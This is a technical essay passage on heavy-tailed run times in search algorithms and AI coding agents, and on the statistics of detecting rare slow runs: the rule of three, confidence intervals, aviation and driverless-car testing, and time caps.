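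We can picture the search as a tree that branches at each choice. The mistake leads into a subtree without solutions, which the program has to explore completely. *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (Gomes, Fernández and colleagues, 2005) showed that this produces a power law when the probability of a dead-end subtree falls exponentially with its depth and the work of exploring it grows exponentially with its depth.

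Suppose that each extra level makes a subtree half as likely and four times as large. A subtree at least d levels deep then has probability 2^(−d) and takes at least 4^d steps to explore. Since 2^(−d) is (4^d)^(−0.5), the number of steps has a power-law tail with α = 0.5. Each extra level also doubles the contribution to the mean, because the size grows by a factor of four while the probability only halves. In general, if each level multiplies the probability by q and the size by b, then

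α = ln(1/q) / ln b,

and the mean is infinite whenever q times b is at least 1. Neither condition is unusual. Deep mistakes can be exponentially rare and still dominate the average.

The 2005 experiments matched this account. The researchers generated random problems with 17 variables and 8 possible values for each, and ran a simple search at least 10,000 times per problem without a cap. On problems with few constraints, deeper dead ends were exponentially rarer and the running times had heavy tails. On problems with many constraints, both patterns disappeared, and nearly every run was long, so no run was much longer than the others. The heavy tails therefore occurred on problems where a typical run is short and a user would least expect a very long one.

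Run times on unsolvable problems showed no heavy tails in the study from 2000. To prove that no solution exists, the program has to rule out every possibility, so it can't finish early through a lucky guess.

The solver's design also affects how heavy the tail is. On the same logistics problem, α was 0.36 for Satz and 0.67 for Relsat. Relsat works out which earlier choices caused a conflict and jumps straight back to them. Runs ten times as long are almost five times rarer with Relsat, but just over two times rarer with Satz. Stronger reasoning between choices removed the heavy tail on small quasigroups, which then needed hardly any search, but the heavy tail returned on a 30-by-30 grid. Restarts are the more general remedy, covered in a later section.

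### Local search

A local search starts with a complete but faulty solution and changes one variable at a time until every constraint is satisfied, so it has no search tree. Gomes and colleagues ran the local search program Walksat on the logistics problem where Satz's running times had a heavy tail, and the tail of Walksat's running times fell off quickly. This agrees with Hoos and Stützle's finding that WSAT's running times on a single formula are close to exponentially distributed.

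In *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, Wörz and Lorenz (2021) studied a technique that adds redundant clauses to a formula before local search begins. The new formula has the same solutions but may be easier or harder to solve. For each original formula, they made 5,000 random rewrites, solved each rewrite 100 times and recorded its average number of steps. The experiments took 80 years of processor time.

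The averages had long tails and fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms followed a normal distribution. Where the fit failed at the far end, very hard rewrites were usually more common than it predicted. Because each data point is an average over 100 runs, the tail reflects differences between rewrites, and repeated runs on one formula could still have short tails. But for someone using the technique, the rewrite is part of the run, so an unlucky rewrite means a long wait.

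A comparison can reverse without a power law. A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, but its mean can be far above its median. Its spread is usually measured by the geometric standard deviation, a factor chosen so that about two-thirds of runs fall between the median divided by it and the median multiplied by it. If a method had lognormal running times and a median of 1 minute, like A, its mean would reach B's 5 minutes when this factor was about 6.

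### AI agents on the same task

An AI agent works in rounds. In each round, the language model reads the conversation so far and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the result is added to the conversation. Because the model rereads the earlier text every round, a run with ten times as many rounds uses roughly a hundred times as many tokens if each round adds the same amount of text. Providers charge less for text the model has already read, but in a detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that rereading was still the largest part of the cost.

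Growth with the square of the number of rounds can make a tail heavier, even though it is much slower than the exponential growth of a search tree. If the number of rounds has a power-law tail with exponent α, the number of tokens has one with exponent α/2. An agent with α = 1.5 for rounds would have a finite mean number of rounds, but its exponent for tokens would be 0.75, which implies an infinite mean unless the model's maximum conversation length or some other cap limits the tokens.

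Bai and colleagues give two figures for variation on a single task, a factor of up to 30 and a typical factor of 2. The figures are compatible because the 30 is the largest gap among 4,000 combinations of model and task, while the 2 is an average over tasks, which rare extreme cases hardly affect. If 499 of a model's tasks had a ratio of 2 and one had a ratio of 30, the average would be 2.06.

Other measurements suggest that a twofold difference between the cheapest and most expensive runs is normal. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* repeated each setting 15 times, using five tasks from the same benchmark, and found a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs within a setting are roughly lognormal, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. A spread that small would practically never produce a 30-fold difference, so the extreme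 cases must come from tasks or models whose costs vary much more. Bai and colleagues did find that the tasks with the highest average cost also varied most between runs. Large gaps occur with newer models too. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,712 runs of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that token use on one task can vary by more than a factor of ten.

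A 30-fold gap is modest compared with A's slow run, which takes 10,000 times as long as an ordinary one. If an agent usually costs $1 and occasionally $30, and its rival always costs $5, their average costs are equal when the probability of a $30 run is 4/29, or about 1 in 7. People would notice expensive runs that common without a special study.

It is harder to tell whether agents have much rarer and much longer runs. Four runs of a task have only a 0.4% chance of including a one-in-1,000 run. If every task carried that risk, the full 16,000 runs would include about 16 such runs, and a cost 10,000 times the usual would have stood out. The data therefore count against a risk like A's on every task, unless some limit cut the runs short. They provide little evidence about a risk confined to a few tasks, because each task had only four runs per model.

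### What makes agents' runs expensive

The repeated viewing and editing that Bai and colleagues found in expensive runs was most common in the models that used the most tokens. About half of those models' file actions were repeats. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them could solve than on the 230 that all of them could. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognise when they are unable to solve a task. A model working on such a task resembles the backtracking program in its subtree, except that the program never tries the same thing twice.

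Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four coding agents 404 bugs that each required edits in several places, and compared the failed repairs with the successful ones. Failed repairs took 1.3 times as long as successful ones with Qwen Code, 1.7 times with Codex, 2.0 times with Claude Code and 5.4 times with Gemini CLI. Averaged over the four agents, failures took 724 seconds and successes 286. Each agent tried each bug only once, so its failures and successes were on different bugs, and the failures may have taken longer partly because those bugs were harder.

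In failed repairs, Gemini CLI edited more and tested less, often making several edits in a row without checking any of them, while Claude Code searched more and edited less. Failures accounted for 88% of the money spent on Gemini CLI, close to the 91% of A's total time that its slow runs take. But Gemini CLI failed on 57% of the bugs, so a few dozen runs would reveal the problem, whereas hundreds of runs of A could include no slow ones.

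The same study contains a real example of one run dominating an average, though the average measures damage rather than cost. Nashid and colleagues counted failing tests before and after each repair. About nine in ten of Qwen Code's repairs left the number no higher than before, but on average its repairs added 1.5 failing tests, and the worst added 543. That one repair accounts for about nine-tenths of the net damage across just under 400 testable repairs, and without it the average would be about 0.1. Gemini CLI's worst repair added 488, and leaving it out would lower that agent's average from 2.1 to about 0.8. One such repair per agent is too few to tell whether they happen once in 100 repairs or once in 2,000.

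### Very long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to get stuck. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes, since repeated failures can turn a 20-step task into an 80-step run. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, the median attempt used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million, about 115 times as many. These attempts cover different tasks, models and scaffoldings, so the ratio does not measure variation between repeated runs of the same task. Within each task, the cheapest fifth of attempts passed slightly more often than the most expensive fifth (11.3% against 8.3%).

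One attempt in that benchmark made the same tool call 877 times in a row. A streak that long would have been practically impossible if the agent had even a 5% chance of trying something else at each step. Loops like this are a plausible source of very slow runs, because the agent gets no closer to leaving the loop as it repeats the call.

Repeated runs of one very long task are scarce. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes a system of agents that runs research experiments, reports five repeats of one campaign with GPT-5.2. Each run used between 74 and 97 million input tokens, so the highest count was only 1.3 times the lowest. A typical campaign contains about 50 experiments, so high and low token counts partly cancel out. Five runs would also almost certainly miss a 1-in-1,000 event, and at $50 to $70 per run, a thousand repeats would cost at least $50,000.

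Time limits hide how long many slow runs would have taken. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unsuccessful runs (79%) hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working. These runs are censored, meaning we know only that they would have taken more than 90 minutes. Most were probably far from done, since their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model.

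Records of everyday use contain far more runs, but they mix different tasks. *TraceLab* (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents and found that a few very long sessions dominate. Individual steps are just as uneven. In Claude sessions, the median step added 857 tokens to the conversation. The average was 8,479, and at least 90% of steps added fewer than that. The largest 1% of steps contributed at least 27% of all tokens added. Some of this unevenness comes from differences in what people ask for.

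Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before handing control back to the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of more ambitious use.

We can learn little about still rarer runs from these two percentiles. If we take them as 45 seconds and 45 minutes, a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.5 fits both, and so does a lognormal distribution. The longest run in a million would last about 7 hours under the lognormal and about 3 days under the Pareto.

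## How many runs it takes to detect a rare slow run

Testing A takes between about 3,000 and 100,000 runs, depending on the aim. The tester may want to see a slow run happen, to show that slow runs are too rare to matter, to measure how often they occur, or to compare A with another method.

| Aim | Formula | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one slow run, with 95% probability | n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) | 2,995 |
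| Show from clean runs alone that slow runs are rarer than break-even | n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p*) ≈ 3/p* | about 7,490 |
| Estimate p to within about 10% | n ≈ (1 − p) / (p·r²) | about 100,000 |
| Show that A's mean is above B's, with 80% power | n ≈ 7.85·s² / (m − b)² | about 21,800 |
| Tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, with 80% power | n ≈ 7.85·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² | about 47,000 per method |

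Here p is the probability of a slow run, p* is the break-even probability of 4/9,999, and r is the typical error in the estimate of p, as a fraction of p. A's running time has mean m and standard deviation s, and b is B's running time of 5 minutes. A clean run is a test run that was not slow. All five formulas assume independent runs.

### Seeing one slow run

If each run has probability p of being slow, the probability that none of n independent runs is slow is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives the first formula. A 95% chance of seeing at least one slow run therefore takes 299 runs if p is 1 in 100, 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. For small p the number is close to 3/p, so the test must include enough runs to produce about three slow ones on average.

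The tester doesn't know p, but can set it in the formula to the smallest probability that would change the decision. For A against B, this is the break-even probability, about 1 in 2,500, which gives 7,488 runs. If slow runs are at least that common, the tester has at least a 95% chance of seeing one in that many runs.

### What clean runs rule out

If none of the 7,488 runs is slow, slow runs could still be more common than the break-even rate, but if they were, the tester would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing none. By convention, that chance is low enough to rule the possibility out.

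The same reasoning gives an upper bound on p after any number of clean runs. The bound is the value of p at which n clean runs would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean runs and about 0.3% after 1,000, which is still three times the true frequency of A's slow run.

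Medicine has used the rule of three since 1983, when Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), complaining that some were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives an example very close to a 100-run test of A. A hospital short of heart monitors moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds, and none of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest. By the rule, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

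The bound does not mean that p lies below 3/n with 95% probability, because that claim would require an assumption about how likely different values of p were before the test.

Even a good method can easily fail a test that allows no slow runs. If A were slow only once in 10,000 runs, it would be faster than B on average but would have only a 47% chance of completing 7,488 runs without a slow one. The tester can instead plan a longer test that allows one slow run. The upper bound on the slow-run rate after one slow run in n is about 4.74/n, so this test takes about 11,860 runs, and A would pass 67% of the time. If the test allows two slow runs, it takes about 15,740 runs, and A would pass 79% of the time.

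The tester must choose between these plans before the first run. Someone who plans for 7,488 clean runs, sees a slow one, and then extends the test to 11,860 gives the method two chances to pass. A method exactly at break-even would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### What a 100-run test of A reports

In 90% of 100-run tests of A, every run takes one minute. The sample mean is then 1 minute and the standard deviation is zero, so the usual standard error (the standard deviation divided by √n) is also zero. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the sample mean, so it starts and ends at 1 minute and excludes the true mean of 10.999 minutes.

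In another 9% of cases, the test contains one slow run. The mean is then about 101 minutes, and the interval extends from −95 to 297 minutes, which includes the true mean but also many impossible negative times. Over many repetitions of the test, the "95%" interval contains the true mean about 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 runs, it still does so only 63% of the time.

Real one-minute runs would vary a little. If their standard deviation were 6 seconds, 100 of them would give an interval from about 0.98 to 1.02 minutes. This is more misleading than an interval of zero width, which might make a reader suspicious.

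The standard error fails because it estimates A's variability from the sample alone. A's true standard deviation is 316 minutes, and practically all of it comes from slow runs, so a sample without a slow run can't be used to estimate it. The usual interval also relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. For A, this approximation is good only if the sample contains many slow runs. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of test miles for driverless cars, uses the normal approximation when more than 30 failures are expected. By that standard, a test of A requires more than 30,000 runs.

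The bootstrap is a popular alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and computes an interval from the spread of their means. But if all 100 runs in a test took one minute, every new sample is identical, and the interval again has zero width. If 1,000 runs include one slow run, the bootstrap interval goes from 1 to about 31 minutes, which is reasonable. However, 37% of 1,000-run tests include no slow run, and their intervals have zero width.

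Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same faults in small tests of language models where each answer is either right or wrong. On a real benchmark of 20 questions about using tools, some of the usual intervals had zero width and others included accuracies below 0% or above 100%. They also simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3 to 100 questions each, from models whose true accuracy they knew. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

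A drop from 95% to 92.5% is mild compared with A's 9.5%. In the main simulation, a model's true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so very few of the models failed as rarely as A does. Bowyer and colleagues chose not to name a sample size above which the usual method is safe, because it depends on the context. A few hundred questions may be enough for a model that is right 60% of the time, but A needs more than a few thousand runs.

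### Exact intervals

A better approach is to count the slow runs, find an interval for their probability p, and use it to calculate a range for the mean. The standard exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of events. It excludes only values of p that would make the observed count too unlikely. For no slow runs in 100, the 95% upper bound is 2.95%. If the tester knows that a slow run takes 10,000 minutes, A's mean could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 296 minutes. This range is too wide to tell whether A or B is faster on average.

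With one slow run in 100, the exact two-sided 95% interval for p is 0.025% to 5.4%. This includes the break-even probability of 0.04%, so by this standard one week-long run is not enough evidence to reject method A, though two in 100 would be.

For events as rare as A's slow run, the exact interval is a safer choice than the Bayesian or Wilson intervals that Bowyer and colleagues prefer. They consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide, and the Wilson interval, an approximation, performs well in most small samples. But the Wilson interval for one slow run in 100 begins at 0.18%, which excludes the true value of 0.1%, so it contains the true value in only 90.5% of 100-run tests of A, compared with 99.5% for the exact interval.

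In medicine, *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods for confidence intervals can't be applied when there are no adverse events, and that researchers often give no interval in such cases. A reader who sees "0 of 100" without an interval can still use the rule of three.

### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the expected value of p after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2). After 100 clean runs that is 1 in 102, so A's expected running time is 99 minutes. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and gives an expected value of 1 in 202 and an expected running time of about 50 minutes. B therefore has the lower expected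 running time under both priors, even though each of A's 100 test runs took a minute.

Neither default prior is realistic for a program that someone chose to write. The uniform prior, for example, treats a method as equally likely to be slow more than half the time or less than half the time. The table gives the number of clean runs after which A's expected time drops below B's 5 minutes under four priors, with the 95% bound for comparison.

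| Starting point | Clean runs needed to prefer A |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 2,498 |
| Jeffreys prior | 1,249 |
| Experience equivalent to 1 slow run in 1,000 earlier runs | 1,500 |
| Even odds that A is never slow or is slow 1 time in 1,000 | about 400 |
| No prior, 95% upper bound below break-even | 7,488 |

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice, and here the two defaults differ by a factor of two. The paper also criticises the use of 95% upper bounds in decisions. Minimising expected time requires the expected value of p, and a deliberately pessimistic bound would keep someone using B long after the evidence favoured A. The paper recommends putting all available knowledge into the prior and says "it is better to be candid than conservative".

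That is sound advice for someone deciding for themselves, but it is harder to follow when one party has to convince another. A seller who starts from even odds that the product never fails needs only 400 clean runs, and a more optimistic seller needs none. With the 95% bound, some runs are wasted, but the seller can't shorten the test by choosing a convenient prior.

The difference between zero and almost zero can matter a great deal. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false positive, everyone who tests positive has the condition. If it gives a false positive for 1 in 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. After 13,000 correct negatives, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 3 in 13,000, and at that rate only 1.7% of those who test positive have the condition.

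### Measuring how often slow runs occur

The natural estimate of p is the number of slow runs divided by the number of runs. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (p·r²).

For A and r = 10%, this is 99,900 runs. When p is small, the expected number of slow runs is close to 1/r², here 100, whatever the exact value of p. Estimating p to within about 5% takes 400 slow runs, or about 400,000 runs of A.

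On one machine, 99,900 runs of A would take about two years, most of it spent on the 100 or so slow runs. Few decisions need that much precision. Here the true p is two and a half times the break-even probability, so a much rougher estimate is enough to choose between A and B.

### Comparing two methods

A study comparing two methods usually allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, counting both directions, and a 20% chance of missing a real one, which gives it a power of 80%. These rates give the factor (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85 in the last two formulas of the first table. A's mean exceeds B's by 6 minutes and A's standard deviation is 316 minutes, so the test takes about 21,800 runs of A. It takes no runs of B, because B's time never varies.

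This figure is rough, because it comes from the normal approximation and a test of that size contains only about 22 slow runs. In 21,800 runs, the usual test shows A to be slower on average only if at least 17 runs are slow. A reaches that number 87% of the time. A method exactly at break-even reaches it 0.8% of the time, so the test produces fewer false positives in this direction than the 2.5% the plan allowed.

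A tester who knows that every slow run takes 10,000 minutes can do better by counting the slow runs. If 13,700 runs include at least 11 slow ones, the tester concludes that A's mean is above B's. This rule also has a power of 80%, and it wrongly rejects a method at break-even just under 2.5% of the time.

The normal approximation errs in the opposite, more dangerous direction when the sample has few or no slow runs. After 100 one-minute runs, the usual test gives complete certainty that A is faster than B.

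Comparing two methods that both have rare slow runs takes more runs than testing one, because the tester has to estimate two frequencies. Distinguishing a slow-run frequency of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 runs of each method, with about 47 slow runs of one and 24 of the other. If the methods find the same inputs difficult, running both on the same inputs reduces the number of runs needed, because the shared difficulty cancels out. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this pairing when language models are tested on the same questions. Pairing doesn't help when the methods are slow on different inputs or slow purely by chance.

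### Flight software

Aircraft engineers faced a more severe form of this problem decades ago. Requirements for life-critical systems have often set the acceptable probability of failure at about one in a billion for a flight of up to 10 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to verify such a low probability by testing.

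A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in 10 hours corresponds to one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

One failure would also be weak evidence. For a test that rejects a good system 5% of the time, Butler and Finelli calculated the chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often as it should. That chance is about one half if the test stops at the first failure. Waiting for the third failure reduces it to about 2% but triples the length of the test. Similarly, a handful of slow runs of A is enough to detect a tenfold difference in their frequency, but distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes dozens.

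When a program fails, engineers usually find the fault, repair it and go on testing. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program is. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the same trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This extrapolation is doubtful, since nobody can check whether the trend holds that far.

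Repairs also create a problem for the rule of three. A tester who counts clean runs of the old version toward the new one has to assume that the repair introduced no new faults.

Testing can reach such targets in a few cases. If a system makes one decision a month and the tester can simulate a decision in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at the one-in-a-billion level drops to 16 days. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and its developers generally can't test it much faster than real time.

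Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. A program may well be as reliable as its designers hope, but test runs without failures can't confirm that alone. There are ways to estimate rare failures with fewer runs.

### Driverless cars

In 2013, the death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are no higher than those of human drivers.

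| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

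The first row applies the rule of three to miles instead of runs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. By the end of 2015, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Its mileage was less than 0.5% of the 275 million miles in the first row for deaths.

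The number of runs needed also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, and A would need only 1,733 runs without a slow one to be preferred to B. A method exactly at break-even would pass this test half the time.

Even the larger mileages are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human death rate were constant and known exactly. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and the cars' software would also change many times during the test. The improvement may also be smaller than 20%, and showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Fewer miles might be enough if regulators accepted proof that driverless cars are not much worse than human drivers, and the cars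 were in fact better.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this study and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. It has little effect on the other two figures for deaths, since both tests would involve about 100 deaths.

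### When runs are not independent

All these calculations count every run as new evidence. A repeated run of the same task may add little or nothing.

Suppose a tester runs A four times on each of 500 tasks. If every run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being slow, whatever the task, these are 2,000 independent runs and the tester has a 14% chance of seeing no slow run. But if A is always slow on 1 task in 1,000 and never slow on the others, repeating each task doesn't help, and the tester has a 61% chance of seeing no slow run, the same as with one run per task. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester would need 2,995 different tasks, or 11,980 runs at four per task.

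Many real cases lie in between. If 1 task in 100 is prone to slow runs, and each run of such a task has a 10% chance of being slow, slow runs still make up 1 in 1,000 overall. The tester then has an 18% chance of missing them.

A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a test is worth is

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of runs, k is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If slowness comes entirely from chance, ρ is 0 and the test is worth all 2,000 runs. If it comes entirely from the task, ρ is 1 and the test is worth 500. In the mixed case ρ is about 0.1 and the test is worth about 1,540 runs.

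If the only goal is to catch a slow run, the best use of a fixed number of runs is to try as many different tasks as possible, once each. Repeating tasks produces just as many slow runs on average, but if slowness depends on the task, those slow runs are concentrated on fewer tasks, so the test is more likely to contain no slow runs at all. Repeats are still needed to find out whether slowness comes from chance or from the task.

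Correlation also affects the intervals. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. In small tests, intervals based on the usual standard error contained the true accuracy less often than they should, even when the standard error was adjusted for groups. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate produced intervals that contained the true accuracy often enough.

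Engineers sometimes rely on failures being independent to keep a system safe. For example, three teams write the same flight program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority, so the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider the case where coincident failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, more than 300 times as often. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would then have a 92% chance of seeing none, and they might conclude that the versions were independent.

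Knight and Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An experiment of the same size on much more reliable programs would probably have recorded no shared failures.

Slow runs of A can also share a cause. If A is slow only when the network is congested, 10,000 runs on one quiet night are in effect a single observation. Spreading the test over different days, machines and kinds of input reduces this risk, but the test will still miss any cause that doesn't arise while it is running.

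### How bad an unseen event would be

Clean runs limit how often a slow run can occur, but they don't limit how long it would last. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on A's mean is about

1 + (3/n)(L − 1) minutes,

where L is the length of a slow run, and this grows in proportion to L. The 7,488 clean runs that justify choosing A are enough only if a slow run takes no more than 10,000 minutes. If it could take ten times as long, the tester needs ten times as many.

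The formula can also be solved for the longest slow run at which a clean test still favours A. This is about 136 minutes after 100 clean runs, about 22 hours after 1,000, and about two and a half years after a million. The formula also applies to financial losses. In the earlier example, where A's rare failure destroys customer records worth $1 million, A needs about 750,000 clean tasks to be preferred to B, or 7.5 million if the records are worth $10 million.

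A test that includes a slow run shows only how long that run took. When run times have a heavy tail, the next slow run could easily take many times longer.

L therefore has to come from a source other than the clean runs. Sometimes the program's structure limits it, as when a search has a finite number of possibilities to try. Records of similar systems may show how bad failures can get. For driverless cars, the test counts deaths, so severity is part of the definition of a failure. For running time, the user can also choose L by stopping every run at a cap.

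## Time limits and restarts

If users stop every run of A after 60 minutes, A's average falls from 10.999 minutes to 1.059, which is lower than B's. Each extra minute on the cap adds a thousandth of a minute to A's average, so B is faster on average only if the cap is longer than 4,001 minutes, or nearly three days.

A tester who stops long runs only to save laboratory time gets the same 1.059 minutes. But if A later runs without the cap, it will take about ten times as long on average as it did in the test.

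### What a cap hides

A run that the tester stops at 60 minutes is censored, meaning that its full length is unknown. Counting it as 60 minutes makes the average too low, so the result is a lower bound on the true mean. There is no matching upper bound, because the run could have continued for any length of time.

A reader can still use the result if the tester also reports how many runs reached the cap. Suppose one run in 1,000 did. Then A's true mean is below B's only if the stopped runs would have averaged less than 4,001 minutes. Someone who knows the program may be able to judge whether that is likely.

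Publishing the whole runtime distribution is better still, because users need different information from it. Hoos and Stützle distinguish three situations. With no time limit, the mean may be enough. With a fixed deadline, the mean is nearly meaningless, and the user needs to know the probability of finishing in time. If an answer gradually loses value, the user needs the whole distribution.

A time limit set from the mean alone may have to be much longer than necessary. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and the user wants a limit that 99% of runs will meet. If the user knows only the mean, the shortest limit guaranteed to be long enough is 10,000 seconds. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces it to about 1,100 seconds, and knowing that the distribution is exponential reduces it to about 460 seconds.

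Measuring the distribution takes hardly more work than measuring a stable mean. The tester runs the program many times with a very high cap, then calculates, for each time t, the fraction of all runs, including the stopped ones, that finished by t. Readers can then work out what would happen under any shorter cap. If the tester stopped different runs at different times, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early, can replace this calculation.

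A single cap is especially misleading when two programs' run-time distributions cross. Hoos and Stützle compared two local search programs on the same logical formula. The first often got stuck and solved the formula in only about 9% of its runs, while the second would always solve it eventually. The first was more likely to have solved it with a cap below about 120 steps, and the second with a cap above that, so the choice of cap decided which program looked better. When restarted about every 57 steps, the first program was about 24% faster than the second.

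A common way of estimating a mean from capped runs already assumes restarts. If k of n runs finish, the estimate is

mean of the k finished runs + (n − k)/k × cap.

For 1,000 runs of A, one of which was stopped at 60 minutes, the formula gives 1 + 60/999, or 1.060 minutes. The second term is the time lost on stopped runs for each run that finishes. The result is the expected time for someone who stops each run after an hour and tries again until one finishes. Someone who lets every run continue will need 10.999 minutes on average, a figure that cannot be calculated from the capped runs alone.

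### Guarantees about the mean

Designers of tools that automatically choose a program's settings would like to guarantee that those settings are close to the best. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) explains why no tool can guarantee this when settings are judged by mean running time. However many fast runs a program has had, its next run could be long enough to make the mean arbitrarily large. Earlier tools, including LeapsAndBounds, therefore ignore a user-specified share of the slowest runs.

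The choice between A and B would depend on that share. If the guarantee excludes the slowest 1% of runs, it excludes all of A's slow runs, and A's time is 1 minute. If it excludes only the slowest 0.01%, nine-tenths of A's slow runs still count, and A's time is 10 minutes or more.

Expected utility avoids the problem because an answer that arrives after the cap is worth at least 0 and at most as much as an answer at the cap. The earlier comparison of A and B used the utility exp(−t/60). With that utility, a 60-minute cap stops 0.1% of A's runs, and each of those is worth between 0 and 0.368. A's score is therefore between 0.9825 and 0.9829, even if the stopped runs would never have finished.

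Graham and colleagues used this fact to calculate how much testing a score requires. Suppose the tester wants the estimate to be within 0.1 of the true score with 95% confidence. Half of the permitted error, 0.05, covers the effect of the cap, which must be long enough that any later answer is worth at most 0.05. Here that means 60 × ln 20 minutes, or about three hours, which is three times the time scale of the utility function. The other half covers chance. Every capped run has a utility between 0.05 and 1, so the tester can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. The number of runs is

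m = (ln 40 / 2) × (0.95 / 0.05)² ≈ 666.

This is enough for any method, even one with an infinite mean. The test would take 83 days on one machine if every run reached the cap, but about 13 hours for A. Extra runs can't make up for a cap that is much too short. With a cap of less than about 97 minutes, a method that always takes a week would appear to score more than 0.2, though its true score is practically zero.

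An error of 0.1 is too large to separate A's score of 0.982 from B's 0.920. Reducing the error to 0.06 takes about 1,930 runs, each capped at three and a half hours. Comparing the means is a different question, and it favors B, whereas the scores favor A. Showing that A's mean is above B's takes about 21,800 runs.

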